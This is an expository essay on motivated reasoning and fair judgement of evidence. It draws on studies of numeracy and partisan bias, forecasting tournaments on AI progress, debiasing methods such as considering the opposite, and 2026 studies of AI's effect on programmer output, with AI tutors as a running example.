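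Sellers of new technologies often exaggerate. Advocates of self-driving cars, for example, promised that the cars would cut road deaths by as much as 94%. Shariff and colleagues explain that this figure is the share of fatal accidents whose immediate cause was human error. Using it as a forecast assumes that removing the driver would have prevented all of those accidents and that the software would never cause new ones. People who heard the promise and expected a much smaller benefit were reasoning well.

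How large a discount is reasonable depends on how the seller produced the evidence. Suppose each trial of an AI tutor has an 80% chance of a favourable result if the tutor helps and a 5% chance if it doesn't. An independent team that runs one trial and finds a benefit has provided 16:1 evidence that the tutor helps. Now suppose that the tutor's maker runs five trials and publishes only the best one. A favourable result then has a likelihood ratio of

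$$\frac{1 - 0.2^5}{1 - 0.95^5} \approx \frac{0.9997}{0.226} \approx 4.4.$$

A sceptic who starts at 20% confidence should move to 80% after the independent trial but only to about 52% after the company's. If the company had run fifty trials, its best result should barely change the sceptic's confidence.

If distrust of sellers explains the doubt, the sceptic should be much more impressed by the independent trial than by the company's. The sceptic should also discount a study by a teachers' union that finds the tutor useless, since the union has a stake too. Someone who stays at 20% whoever ran the trial must have another reason. That reason could be an honest doubt about the method, but then the same doubt should apply to trials in which the tutor fails. It helps to ask sceptics before the results arrive which study would change their minds, because a reason invented afterwards is harder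 to judge.

Some objections don't depend on the size of the benefit. A teacher may believe that children should learn from people, or that companies should not train AI on writers' work without their consent. That teacher can accept that an AI tutor raises marks by six points and still vote against keeping it. But neither belief is a reason to doubt that marks rose.

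## Does expertise protect against the bias?

A maths teacher should be better than most people at judging whether an AI tutor raised marks. But one who wants the tutor to fail may also be better at finding faults in the evidence that it worked. In Taber and Lodge's experiments, the students who knew most about politics still read mostly their own side's arguments.

### The motivated numeracy claim

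Kahan, Dawson and colleagues, in *Motivated Numeracy and Enlightened Self-Government*, reported the best-known evidence that skill can make people more divided. They gave 1,111 American adults a nine-question test of numeracy, which means both ability with numbers and a habit of using them carefully. Each person then saw one table of invented results, a design that Hemesath and Tepe later used for AI. Some people saw a trial of a skin cream:

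| | Rash got better | Rash got worse |
|---|---|---|
| Used the cream | 223 | 75 |
| Did not use it | 107 | 21 |

In the table, about 75% of the people who used the cream got better, compared with 84% of those who didn't, so patients did worse with the cream. Most people take a shortcut instead. They compare the 223 users who got better with either the 75 users who got worse or the 107 non-users who got better, and both comparisons make the cream seem to work. Other participants saw the same numbers presented as cities with and without a ban on carrying concealed handguns, where crime had either fallen or risen. The researchers also swapped the column headings for some participants, which reversed the correct answer.

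Participants gave the wrong answer 59% of the time. On the skin cream question, numeracy helped both Democrats and Republicans, and about three-quarters of the most numerate tenth answered correctly. On the gun ban question, only 57% of that group did, and their answers depended on their politics. Kahan and colleagues estimated that partisans who scored seven out of nine for numeracy were 45 percentage points more likely to read the table correctly when the correct answer suited their side than when it did not. For partisans who scored three, the gap was 25 points. The 20-point difference between these gaps has a margin of error of 16 points.

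The proposed reason is that people use their skill selectively. A liberal who glances at the table and concludes that the ban cut crime doesn't want to look further. If the ban seems at first to have raised crime, the same liberal looks for a mistake. Numerate liberals find it, while less numerate ones may be just as keen to but lack the skill.

A simple model shows how this could happen. Suppose that everyone who relies on a shortcut gets the wrong answer, and that people who check succeed with probability s. They check with probability u if the shortcut's answer is unwelcome, and with the lower probability w if it is welcome. The chance of a correct answer is then su when the correct answer suits the person and sw when it doesn't, so the gap is

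$$s(u - w).$$

If people can judge a finding correctly only by checking it, and they check 80% of unwelcome findings but 30% of welcome ones, skill widens the gap in their accuracy. A skilled person whose checks succeed 90% of the time judges 72% of unwelcome findings correctly and 27% of welcome ones, a gap of 45 points. An unskilled person whose checks succeed 30% of the time judges 24% and 9% correctly, a gap of 15 points. Both are equally selective about when to check, and the skilled person is more accurate in both cases. Greater division among skilled people therefore need not mean that they are more biased.

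This pattern could also arise without wishful thinking. People sensibly recheck a sum when the answer surprises them, so a liberal who expects gun bans to work would behave the same way as one who wants them to work. Expectations did seem to matter in the experiment. People with average politics and numeracy did 26 points better when the correct answer was that crime had risen, and Kahan and colleagues suggest that many people of all political views expected the ban to fail.

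### Attempts to repeat the result

Connor, Sullivan and colleagues (2020), in *Motivated numeracy and active reasoning in a Western European sample*, list four earlier successful replications, one of them co-written by Kahan. They then ran their own replication, in which 746 people, mostly British, read a table about whether a stricter immigration policy reduced radicalisation. People's outlooks affected how they read the table, but the more numerate were no more divided than the rest. However, the study was meant to include 1,600 people, so it could easily have missed a modest difference.

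Kahan and a colleague had argued that failed replications might be due to small, unrepresentative samples. To address this objection, Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand (2023) recruited 2,355 people for *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning*. The participants came from a panel designed to represent the American population, and one of the original researchers had confirmed beforehand that it was representative enough. Each person read a table about gun control, health care, illegal immigration, police accountability or taxation, with the same numbers as in the original experiment.

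People were 9.3 points more likely to answer correctly when the answer suited their politics. More numerate people also did better, by almost exactly the same amount whether the answer suited them or not. On gun control, the more numerate half even showed less bias. An answer that suited their politics raised their accuracy by only 2 points, compared with 19 points among the less numerate half, though chance could explain this difference.

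When Stagnaro and colleagues controlled for what people already believed about the policy, the effect of politics shrank only slightly, to 8.1 points. This is some evidence of a motive, although a survey question may not capture everything a person believes about gun control. The results fit less well with selective checking, which predicts a wider gap among skilled people unless they also check more even-handedly. Perhaps many participants chose the answer they preferred without trying the calculation.

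Even the basic effect of politics does not always appear. In *COVID-19 and Politically Motivated Reasoning*, Maguire, Persson and colleagues (2022) gave 1,114 people similar tables about masks, vaccines and other pandemic topics and found no significant differences between Democrats and Republicans.

The difficulty of the calculation seems to matter more than a person's general skill. Gustafsson, Lindholm and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming ideology-consistent biases*, showed people a table about whether allowing Muslim prayer rooms affected support for extremism, then showed it again with help. Instructions on how to do the calculation reduced the bias only slightly, but printing the percentages in the table reduced it substantially.

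### Careful thinkers and new evidence

People can read a table correctly without changing their minds, so *Bayesian or biased?* (Tappin, Pennycook and Rand, 2020) compared people's beliefs with what Bayes' rule required. In the first study, 501 Americans estimated the probability that each of 16 political statements was true, such as a claim about wages under President Obama. After each answer they saw the word "TRUE" or "FALSE", knowing that this feedback was correct two times out of three. Later they judged all the statements again.

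Each message is 2:1 evidence, so someone who starts at 60% and sees "TRUE" should move to 75%. If they report 80%, they have moved five points too far.

Participants also took a test of analytic thinking whose questions had tempting wrong answers. The better they did on it, the closer their final beliefs tended to be to the Bayesian ones. The link was modest, and it was weaker and not statistically significant when the researchers measured deviations as ratios instead of differences. Low scorers responded too little to welcome messages and too much to unwelcome ones. High scorers responded more to welcome messages and less to unwelcome ones, which put them closer to the Bayesian benchmark in both cases. Without that benchmark, a researcher could have mistaken the high scorers' responses for bias.

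Tappin and colleagues found little evidence in either of their two studies that analytic thinking increases political bias. However, their design left little scope for the skill that worried Kahan, finding flaws in evidence, because the evidence was a single word with no methods to criticise. A clever sceptic reading a 40-page study of AI tutors would find far more to criticise.

Cefala and colleagues used material closer to ordinary news. Their 3,682 participants in Austria, Germany and Britain answered 16 quiz questions, most of them on immigration, climate change, inequality or science, and took a short intelligence test. People scored 18 points higher on questions whose correct answers suited their opinions. Intelligence and education both improved scores, even when the correct answers were unwelcome, but their combined effect matched that of opinions only between people at the very bottom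 of both scales and people at the very top. Neither clearly changed the 18-point gap overall.

The results differed by topic. Each step up a five-step education scale widened the gap by about 4 points on science, which included disputed health questions, but narrowed it by about the same amount on immigration. Cefala and colleagues found that people with more ability tended to have stronger opinions on science, and suggest that those opinions may be a larger part of their identity.

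The design of the quiz suggests another explanation. The researchers balanced the questions so that mainstream expert opinion pointed to the wrong answer in half of the science ones. Trusting experts is usually sensible, and educated people may do it more, but it would have failed half the time on these questions. The result could therefore reflect this habit. Cefala and colleagues also ran many comparisons, across four topics and two measures of ability, so one or two of the results could have arisen by chance.

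Participants then took the quiz again, with a hint for each question that was correct 75% of the time. They changed only 31% of the answers that the hint contradicted, even though their original answers were right only about half the time. Among participants who had not underestimated their first score, those who overestimated it more were less willing to change their answers. An expert who overestimates what they know could also give too little weight to good advice, even without wanting any particular answer.

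The evidence therefore gives little support to the claim that numerate people are generally more biased, or to the hope that skill removes the bias. In the largest of these studies, skilled people gave more correct answers, but they were still more accurate when the correct answer was welcome, by about the same margin as less skilled people.

### Do researchers find what they want to find?

Professional researchers have training that most quiz participants lack, but they also have more choices to make. *Ideological bias in the production of research findings* (Borjas and Breznau, 2026) describes two experiments in which researchers reviewed a manuscript without knowing that others had received a version with the opposite conclusion. In one, left-leaning psychologists thought more highly of a study when it found that student activists had better well-being than other students. In the other,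 Norwegian researchers rated a research design higher when its results supported left-liberal views. Lord and colleagues found the same pattern among students, and different priors could explain it here too.

Borjas and Breznau examined whether researchers' views also affect their results. They used data from an earlier project in which 158 researchers, working in 71 teams, analysed the same survey data to test whether immigration reduces public support for social programmes. Before starting, the researchers had said whether they thought immigration laws should be tougher or more relaxed. Borjas and Breznau classed 31 teams as pro-immigration, nine as anti-immigration and the rest as moderate.

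The teams produced 1,253 estimates, ranging from strongly negative to strongly positive. Most were close to zero, and the average differed little between the three kinds of team. But 11.9% of the anti-immigration teams' estimates were negative and statistically significant, compared with 2.8% of the pro-immigration teams'. After adjusting for the teams' academic disciplines, experience and size, Borjas and Breznau found a much larger difference in the averages, equivalent to moving from the 16th to the 63rd percentile of all the estimates.

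They traced much of this to five choices:

- whether to combine people's answers about different programmes, such as health and housing, into one score
- whether to measure immigration by the number of immigrants in a country or by how many arrive each year
- whether to use a statistical model that allows for differences between countries and years
- whether to include every available country
- whether to include the survey from 2016.

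No single choice mattered much, but certain combinations produced unusually high or low estimates. Only pro-immigration teams used the combinations with the highest average estimates, and only anti-immigration teams used those with the lowest. Borjas and Breznau calculate that these choices account for 68% of the adjusted difference. This figure may be too high, because they judged each combination by the average of the estimates it had produced. If only one team used a combination, that average is the team's own result, even if something other than the combination caused it.

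Nobody recorded the analyses that the teams tried and abandoned, so the study can't show whether anyone deliberately looked for a result that suited their views. A team may have stopped once it found a result that made sense to its members. It would then have made the same error as the teacher who watches lessons with the AI tutor only until the good ones outnumber the bad. Other participants rated descriptions of the teams' methods without seeing the results, and they gave the moderate teams the highest average marks.

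Even the existence of the effect is in dispute. Auspurg and Brüderl (2026), in *Fragile Evidence for an Ideological Bias in the Production of Research Finding*, argue that it depends on a coding error that in effect excluded 80 estimates from four teams. Those estimates contradicted the hypothesis, and including them makes the effect statistically insignificant. According to a blog post, *No evidence of ideological bias in immigration research*, the four teams dropped out because each was the only one in its category of academic disciplines. Adjusting for a category that contains only one team fully accounts for that team's result, so its views on immigration cannot explain any of it. According to the post, Auspurg and Brüderl also tried 84 versions of the analysis and found a significant effect in only three, all of which Borjas and Breznau had used.

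*A Lack of Robustness in Robustness Checking from Auspurg and Brüderl* (Borjas and Breznau, 2026) replies that the claim of a coding error is false and stands by the original conclusions. In the original paper, Borjas and Breznau had tried 883 versions of the analysis and found an effect in 88%, by a fairly lenient standard of significance. In another version of the reply, they add that Auspurg and Brüderl have re-examined more than ten studies and found fault with every one, which they suggest may itself be a sign of bias. That is possible, but people who check published work may also choose studies that already look doubtful.

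It is also unclear which result the researchers would have wanted. In a comment under the blog post, a reader points out that some libertarians favour immigration partly because they hope it will reduce support for the welfare state, so they would welcome a negative estimate. Researchers' views were also not assigned at random, and only nine teams opposed immigration. The project is good evidence that competent researchers can reach different results from the same data, but weak evidence that their political views explain the differences.

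Researchers who study AI face similar choices. A team comparing programmers working with and without AI has to decide which tasks to include, whether to count time spent waiting for the software, and what to do about unfinished work. If several combinations are reasonable, a researcher can honestly defend the one that gave the result they hoped for.

### How well did experts forecast AI?

Forecasts have an advantage over analyses of old data because they can later be checked against events. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament for subject experts and superforecasters, people with excellent records in earlier forecasting contests. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2025) compared their predictions with what had happened and found that both groups had underestimated AI.

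Three of the questions were about benchmarks, which are standard tests for AI systems. Another was about a gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians. AI systems achieved this in July 2025. The table shows the probability each group had given to what happened.

| Outcome by mid-2025 | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
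| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the Olympiad | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The experts did better on all four questions. But the questions were not independent, since faster progress in AI would raise all four results together. The results are better described as one development that surprised both groups, and surprised the superforecasters more. Multiplying the ratios between the two columns would make these outcomes about 65 times as probable on the experts' forecasts as on the superforecasters', but that calculation is valid only for independent questions.

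These errors may have simpler explanations than motivated reasoning. The forecasters made their predictions before ChatGPT came out, and past promises about AI had often failed, so caution was reasonable. Superforecasters may take pride in not falling for hype, and experts may not want to look foolish in front of colleagues, but these motives are speculative. Participants in the same tournament also expected too much of some climate technologies, so a general reluctance to believe in new technology can't explain all of their errors.

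Motives could have influenced the experts' forecasts even though their error was smaller. Many AI experts' careers depend on the field, and a wish for rapid progress might have made their forecasts more accurate by accident.

A single forecast error could come from wishful thinking, a bad assumption or bad luck. To identify wishful thinking, a researcher would need to compare people who had the same information but different stakes, as Mayraz did by assigning students to be farmers or bakers. A long series of errors that favour each forecaster's interests would also suggest wishful thinking, especially if people with the opposite stake made the opposite errors. Scoring forecasts can reveal this pattern, but the score itself measures only accuracy.

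### Changing one's mind about timelines

Forecasters have since had several years of surprising results to learn from. The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed experts and superforecasters again in April and May 2026, and published the results that June in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. The survey asked when AI would outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming this happens during the century, the median expert said 2050 and the median superforecaster said 2047.

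The earlier underestimates are a reason to suspect that these dates are too late, but they do not justify an enthusiast in dismissing the dates, because the forecasters may already have allowed for their past errors. The question is also much more demanding than a benchmark. Because it covers "every" occupation, the date depends on the one that is hardest for AI, and AI could transform most office work long before then.

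Others have moved to much earlier dates. Earlier in 2026, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel would have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, published that November, Patel instead expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030, largely because of how quickly AI had advanced in mathematics.

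Publicly abandoning a position is hard, and Patel named the evidence responsible, so other people can judge whether it justifies the change. They may reasonably disagree without either side engaging in motivated reasoning. Someone who thinks that mathematical ability carries over to most intellectual work should change their view a lot in response to the same news, while someone who thinks mathematics is a special case, because software can check a proof and give an AI immediate feedback, should change theirs less.

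Changing one's mind does not guarantee good reasoning either. People can change their views to match those of their friends or audience, and a dramatic forecast may attract more listeners than a cautious one. Patel's prediction about AI researchers should be testable by about the end of 2028. If it fails, Patel's later comments on the evidence from mathematics will reveal more about motives than the failed forecast will.

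## What helps one person judge more fairly?

Most people already think they are being fair, so asking them to be fair gives them nothing new to do. Psychologists and economists have tried more specific methods, each meant to interrupt a particular step in biased reasoning.

### Considering the opposite

Readers can check whether they are looking harder for flaws in a study because they dislike its findings by asking if they would have given it the same rating had it used the same methods and found the opposite. Suppose the sceptical maths teacher gives a favourable study of AI tutors three out of ten because the classes had volunteered. If the teacher would have given seven to a study that used the same methods but found that marks fell, volunteering can't be the whole reason for the low rating.

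In *Considering the opposite*, Lord, Lepper and Preston (1984) compared getting people to consider the opposite with asking them to be as fair and unbiased as possible. They ran two experiments with 150 people in all, one on how people assess new evidence on social issues and the other on how they test a hunch about someone's personality. The researchers either told people to consider the opposite or gave them materials that made the opposite possibility more obvious. In both experiments, this corrected the bias more than the request to be fair did. A wish to please the researchers is unlikely to explain the difference, since the request to be fair made the desired behaviour plainer.

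Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer applied the strategy to anchoring, people's tendency to estimate close to a number they have just heard. The number had less effect on experts who first listed arguments against it. A head teacher told by a salesperson that a tutor saves six hours a week could list reasons why six might be wrong before making an estimate. The result is encouraging, but it isn't a replication of the 1984 experiments, because a number can influence people who don't care whether it is right.

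Considering the opposite can also help a reader who doesn't mind what the answer is. In the earlier example, a study that found no benefit should have lowered an enthusiast's confidence in the tutor from 80% to 57%, and their trust in the study from 50% to 29%. If the enthusiast first lowers their trust in the study to 29% because of its result, and only then works out how much the result should count, the evidence against the tutor shrinks from 3:1 to 1.8:1 and their confidence falls only to 69%. They have counted their prior twice, a mistake they can avoid by judging the methods as if the result could have gone either way.

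### Rewards and requests for accuracy

Another approach is to give people a stronger reason to be accurate, so that they keep thinking after they reach an answer they like. Prior, Sood and Khanna (2015) tested this in *You Cannot be Serious*, using Americans' knowledge of the economy under President George W. Bush. They surveyed 618 people in 2004 and 1,511 in 2008, asking five factual questions about matters such as unemployment and the federal debt, with a time limit to stop people looking up the answers. They offered some participants $1 or $2 for each correct answer. In 2008 they told others that it was "really important" to answer as accurately as they could.

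Without an incentive, people's mistakes tended to favour their own party. The researchers measured this bias by taking the share of answers that were wrong in the party's favour and subtracting the share that were wrong in the other direction. The table shows the results for 2008, when the questions did not mention the president.

| Answers | No incentive | Appeal for accuracy | $2 per correct answer |
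|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong, in favour of own party | 38.3% | 34.9% | 34.1% |
| Correct | 33.2% | 33.5% | 35.7% |
| Wrong, against own party | 28.4% | 31.6% | 30.3% |
| Partisan bias (percentage points, before rounding) | 9.9 | 3.4 | 3.8 |

The appeal cost nothing and reduced the bias about as much as payment did, though both reductions are uncertain, with standard errors of more than three points. Across the two surveys, payment cut the bias by about half, from 11.5 points to 6.1. Bullock, Gerber and colleagues also paid people for correct answers in *Partisan Bias in Factual Beliefs about Politics* (2015), and Prior and colleagues describe the findings as broadly consistent with their own.

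When payment narrows the gap between the parties' answers, people haven't necessarily reasoned better, because some may have been misstating their beliefs to support their side. Suppose 100 Democrats all privately think that unemployment is 5%, but 12 of them say 8% to make a Republican president look bad. If $2 persuades those 12 to say 5%, the gap shrinks although nobody has changed their mind. Other people may have had no answer ready and guessed from their politics until the money made them think harder. The results fit both explanations, but asking the same people again without payment might help to distinguish them, since those who had thought harder would have a better answer to keep, while those who had misstated their beliefs could do so again.

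How someone can become fairer in private depends on whether they believe what they say. A teacher who calls the tutor useless in the staff room but uses it at home only needs a reason to be candid, while one who sincerely thinks it useless needs to examine the evidence differently. A reward can't supply evidence they have never seen, but a small bet on next term's marks may still be worth making, because it makes people ask themselves what they really expect.

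Having to justify an opinion can also strengthen the accuracy goal. In the experiment by Bolsen, Druckman and Cook on the 2007 energy law, people who expected to justify their position ignored the parties' endorsements, presumably because a party's endorsement is a weak reason to give a stranger. A head teacher could ask both maths teachers to explain their verdicts on the tutor in writing. This is less likely to help if they know which verdict the head wants, since they may then look for reasons that will please the head.

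### Deciding in advance what would count

A person who states a standard before seeing a result should find it harder to invent a reason for dismissing the result afterwards. Lilley and Wheaton (2024), in *Are Preconceptions Postconceptions?*, studied this with 2,000 Americans on nine topics, including climate change, gun control and policing. For each topic, they randomly divided people into three groups. One group gave an opinion, for example on whether the government should take strong action on climate change. Another first learned a relevant fact, such as that, according to NASA, 19 of the past 20 years had been the hottest on record. The third group said what their opinion would be if this were true, without learning whether it was.

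People who considered a fact hypothetically said it would change their opinions. But people who learned that it was true gave much the same opinions, on average, as people who hadn't learned it. This gap between the predicted and actual effects came mainly from facts that didn't suit a person's politics.

At the end of the survey, Lilley and Wheaton told the hypothetical group the true figures and asked for their actual opinions. People mostly did what they had said they would on the questions they had already answered, but on closely related questions they showed almost as much bias as people who had made no commitment. For example, someone who had said how the temperature record would affect their belief in climate change could still ignore the record when asked about government action. A week later, much of the bias had returned even on the original questions, though some benefit seemed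 to remain.

Lilley and Wheaton call this the first evidence they know of for a way to reduce motivated reasoning, although Lord, Lepper and Preston had reported one 40 years earlier. The survey is good evidence that people change their minds less than they say they will, but weaker evidence about why. The hypothetical group considered three possible figures for each fact, so they may have thought their answers ought to vary. The researchers classed a fact as unwelcome to a party if its supporters' typical guess was further from the truth than the other party's, so unwelcome facts were also more surprising. If people generally exaggerate how much a surprising fact would change their minds, unwelcome facts would produce the largest gap between predicted and actual change even without motivated reasoning. Those who kept to their earlier answers may also have wanted to look consistent.

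Whatever the reason, the results suggest writing down a standard for each question that a study might affect, and keeping the note.

### A worked example: a trial of an AI tutor

Suppose the sceptical teacher hears about a new randomised trial of an AI tutor. The teacher thinks there is a 20% chance the tutor helps, meaning it raises marks by at least three points out of 100. Before opening the paper, the teacher writes down three possible results and how likely each would be if the tutor helped and if it didn't. Bayes' rule then gives how confident the teacher should be after each result. The last column shows the same calculation for the enthusiast.

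| Result of the trial | Chance if the tutor helps | Chance if it doesn't | Sceptic, starting at 20% | Enthusiast, starting at 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gain of three marks or more, clearly above zero | 60% | 5% | 75% | 98% |
| Gain clearly below three marks | 10% | 60% | 4% | 40% |
| Anything else | 30% | 35% | 18% | 77% |

Each teacher has now named a result that would change their mind. The sceptic would accept that the tutor probably helps if the result were a clear gain, and the enthusiast would accept that it probably doesn't if the result were a clear failure.

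The teachers can also check that their standards are consistent. If H is the claim that the tutor helps and the possible results are $E_1$, $E_2$ and so on, then

$$P(H) = \sum_i P(E_i)\,P(H \mid E_i).$$

The average of a person's possible later beliefs, weighted by how likely they think each result is, must equal their present belief. Based on the figures in the table, the sceptic should put the chance of a clear gain at 16%, a clear failure at 50% and any other result at 34%. The sceptic's beliefs after these results would be 75%, 4% and 18% respectively, and their weighted average is 20%, which equals the sceptic's present belief.

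If the sceptic had instead written that a clear gain would leave their confidence at 20%, because it would only show that the researchers had run the trial badly, while a clear failure would still lower it to 4%, the average would be about 11%. That is inconsistent with the 20% they started with. A sceptic whose confidence in the tutor would fall after a failure has to let it rise after a success.

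The teacher also lists flaws that would make the trial less convincing, such as an exam written by the tutor's maker. A commitment on one question may not carry over to related ones, so the teacher adds a separate note on whether the school should keep the tutor. Even a clear gain might not justify the cost if the school had to lose a teaching assistant to pay for it.

The paper reports a gain of four marks, with a 95% interval from one to seven. By the teacher's own standard, their confidence should rise to 75%. The teacher then notices that the trial lasted only one term, which wasn't on the list of flaws. This could be a fair objection, since the novelty of a tutor might raise marks for a few months. But if the teacher would have accepted a one-term trial that found no gain without objecting to its length, they should at least ask whether a slow start could have hidden a benefit. They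 can still change the standard, as long as they record the change and the reason.

A written standard can still reflect the motives of the person who set it. The sceptic's 20% may be too low because they want the tutor to fail, or they may demand a gain of 15 marks, which few teaching methods could deliver. The teacher can check for this by applying the same standard to something they like, such as smaller classes. Researchers use a similar safeguard when they register their analyses in advance.

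### Warnings about politicisation

Warnings are meant to reach people before a misleading message does. Bolsen and Druckman define politicisation as emphasising the uncertainty inherent in all science to cast doubt on a scientific consensus. In 2015 they published two experiments on politicisation, with 2,484 American participants in total. Half were asked about carbon nanotubes and half about fracking, which extracts oil and gas by injecting liquid into rock under high pressure.

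Some participants read only about a favourable study. Others also read that advocates use evidence selectively, making it unclear what to believe. Some of these participants received a warning before they read these doubts. In the nanotube version, they read that a consensus of scientists considered nanotubes better for the environment than other ways of producing energy, and that people should not politicise the question. Others received an almost identical correction after the doubts. One group that received the correction had also been told to be even-handed and to expect to justify their opinions.

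| What people read | Support fracking | Support carbon nanotubes |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 17% | 22% |
| Favourable study | 95% | 94% |
| Study and doubts | 4% | 17% |
| Warning, then study and doubts | 95% | 95% |
| Study and doubts, then correction | 20% | 32% |
| The same, with the request to be even-handed and justify opinions | 85% | 76% |

The warning seems to have completely cancelled the effect of the doubts. Bolsen and Druckman acknowledge that these effects are probably close to the largest possible, because most people knew little about either technology.

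The warning is a poor model for fair judgement, however. In Bolsen and Druckman's account, it works through motivated reasoning, by giving people a first opinion that they then defend against later messages. The researchers told participants afterwards that it was debatable whether the consensus existed, so a warning can evidently work even when its central claim is in doubt. The warning also gave people a new argument for the technology, which could lead an honest reader to support it more. The company that makes an AI tutor could use the same technique by telling teachers to ignore "politicised" criticism before they hear any.

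Warnings can also make people less curious. Between 56% and 73% of people who read the doubts asked for more information about the technology, compared with 7% to 9% of those who read only about the favourable study, but the warning reduced these requests.

Asking people to be even-handed and justify their opinion looks more useful, since it greatly increased the effect of the correction. But the experiments measured support, which has no correct level, so they can't show that these people judged the evidence better.

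The doubts were vague and named no faulty study, yet support for fracking was 4% among people who read them and 95% among people who read only about the favourable study. When someone calls the evidence on a technology uncertain, a reader can ask which finding is uncertain and by how much. Readers can also question a claim that scientists agree by asking which scientists are meant and what they agree on.

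### Seeing one's own bias

People notice bias in others more readily than in themselves, which psychologists call the bias blind spot. One likely reason is that they can examine their own thoughts but see only other people's conclusions. A teacher who asks themselves whether they want the tutor to fail may find only good arguments against the tutor. Lilley and Wheaton's participants also described themselves as more open to new facts than they turned out to be.

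Learning about motivated reasoning can make someone less fair if they apply it only to their opponents. An enthusiast might dismiss every critic of AI tutors as a teacher afraid of losing their job, and never ask how recommending the tutors for a year has affected their own judgement. A written standard helps because the enthusiast can check their verdict against it without having to detect their own motives.

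People who suspect themselves of bias may correct too much. Strack, Schwarz and colleagues (1993) exposed participants to certain character traits in a task that seemed unrelated to a judgement they made later. Participants who were not reminded of the task shifted their judgements towards those traits, while those who were reminded shifted away from them, apparently because they were trying to remove the task's influence. People may also need to correct in the other direction. Petty and Wegener (1993), in *Flexible Correction Processes in Social Judgment*, studied how people correct when the context has pushed their judgements away from it.

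The appeal for accuracy in Prior and colleagues' survey may also have caused some overcorrection. It hardly changed the share of correct answers but raised the share of wrong answers that were unfavourable to people's own party by about three percentage points, though that increase could be due to chance. METR raised the possibility that its own staff had overcorrected too, as they reported smaller gains from AI than other groups did.

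The right correction for motivated reasoning may be small. If an enthusiast is 60% sure that a tutor works, and their wishes have multiplied the odds by about 1.2, as in Thaler's experiment, they should lower their estimate to about 56%. Lowering it to 40% would replace a small error with a larger one in the opposite direction. A threatened job or a large investment might justify a bigger correction, but people can't easily measure the strength of their own motives. They can instead ask how they would have rated the same study if it had found the opposite result, which doesn't require them to measure their motives.

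## How can a study of AI's benefits guard against its authors' wishes?

People who study AI's benefits often hope for a particular result. Their choices of outcome, comparison, participants, analysis and headline each let them favour that result, perhaps without noticing. A reader can guard against this by writing down a standard before opening a paper, and researchers can do something similar for a whole study. The claim that AI doubles programmers' output is a useful example because two large studies from 2026 contain figures that enthusiasts and sceptics could each cite.

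He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company. In June 2025 its chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of pull requests (proposed code changes) merged into the product per engineer within a year. Active developers submitted an average of 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, 2.09 times as many.

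Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They estimated the combined effect of three kinds of AI tool: autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work alone. The tools raised the number of commits (saved sets of changes) by 180% but the number of software releases by only 30%.

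| Measure | With AI, compared with before or without | Who would quote it | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | 17.3 times | Enthusiasts | Demirer and colleagues |
| Commits | 2.8 times | Enthusiasts | Demirer and colleagues |
| Pull requests per active developer | 2.09 times | Enthusiasts | He and colleagues |
| Pull requests, compared with colleagues in the same month | 1.46 times | Either side | He and colleagues |
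| Releases | 1.3 times | Sceptics | Demirer and colleagues |
| Total use of new apps in their first three months | No increase | Sceptics | Demirer and colleagues |

LeadDev's *AI isn't making developers more productive* (2026) contrasts a 741% increase in code with a 20% increase in releases when agents work alongside the developer. But 20% more releases is still a gain, so the figures don't support the headline.

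### Fixing the outcome in advance

Researchers who choose an outcome before they see any data can't pick the one that turned out best. The company that He and colleagues studied had named its measure, the size of the increase and a deadline in advance. It therefore couldn't have chosen pull requests because they happened to double. It reached its target in the tenth month, both by the researchers' count and by its own measure, which rose to 2.31 times the earlier level.

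They could still object that pull requests are a poor measure of output, especially once developers know their employer is counting them. He and colleagues checked whether developers had split their work into smaller pieces, and found that the median pull request had grown from 35 lines to 61. Extra working days explained at most a fifth of the gain. The added work also included proportionally more new features and bug fixes. Cheating is therefore an unlikely explanation, but He and colleagues acknowledge that these checks don't show how much the added code achieved.

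The meaning of the measure also changed during the study. The share of pull requests reviewed by a human fell from 89% to 68%, while the share with an automated review rose from about 19% to 84%, so "merged" no longer implied as much human checking. The share of pull requests that undid earlier changes did not rise, which is reassuring, but this measure misses many kinds of fault.

If "output" means finished software, a better outcome would have been releases per developer, measured 21 to 30 weeks after they start using AI. The claim would count as true if that number at least doubled. By this standard, the 30% increase that Demirer and colleagues found contradicts the claim for the developers they studied, while the company's pull requests don't test it. An enthusiast might fairly object that 30 weeks is too short for better tools to lead to more releases, but they should raise that objection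 before seeing the result.

Even this outcome needs careful wording. Demirer and colleagues measured releases as a percentage of each developer's earlier number, so they had to leave out anyone who had released nothing in the weeks before adopting AI, including people whose first release was possible only because of AI. A company that mainly cares about its customers might instead count new features that people still use three months after release.

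Some evidence from medicine suggests that trials find benefits less often when researchers must fix their main outcome in advance. The health researchers Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin examined 55 large American trials of drugs and dietary supplements for heart disease. Of the 30 published before 2000, 17 found a significant benefit on their main outcome. Of the 25 published later, when researchers had to register their main outcome publicly before starting, only two did. Registration probably explains part of this fall, but standard treatment had also improved, which made it harder for a new drug to show a benefit.

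### Choosing a fair comparison

Programmers who choose to use AI differ from those who don't. At one company, early adopters were submitting far more pull requests than their colleagues before they started using AI. A researcher who compared the two groups afterwards would have credited AI with a difference that already existed.

He and colleagues instead compared each developer with their own past, then subtracted the change in the same month among coworkers whose use of AI had stayed the same. This gave their main estimate of 1.46 times as many pull requests. The method removes the effect of anything that reached the whole company at once, such as a new deadline. It also removes any benefit of AI that reached everyone together, for example through automated reviewers. He and colleagues therefore conclude that AI multiplied the company's pull requests by between about 1.5 and 2.09, and that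 their data can't narrow the range further.

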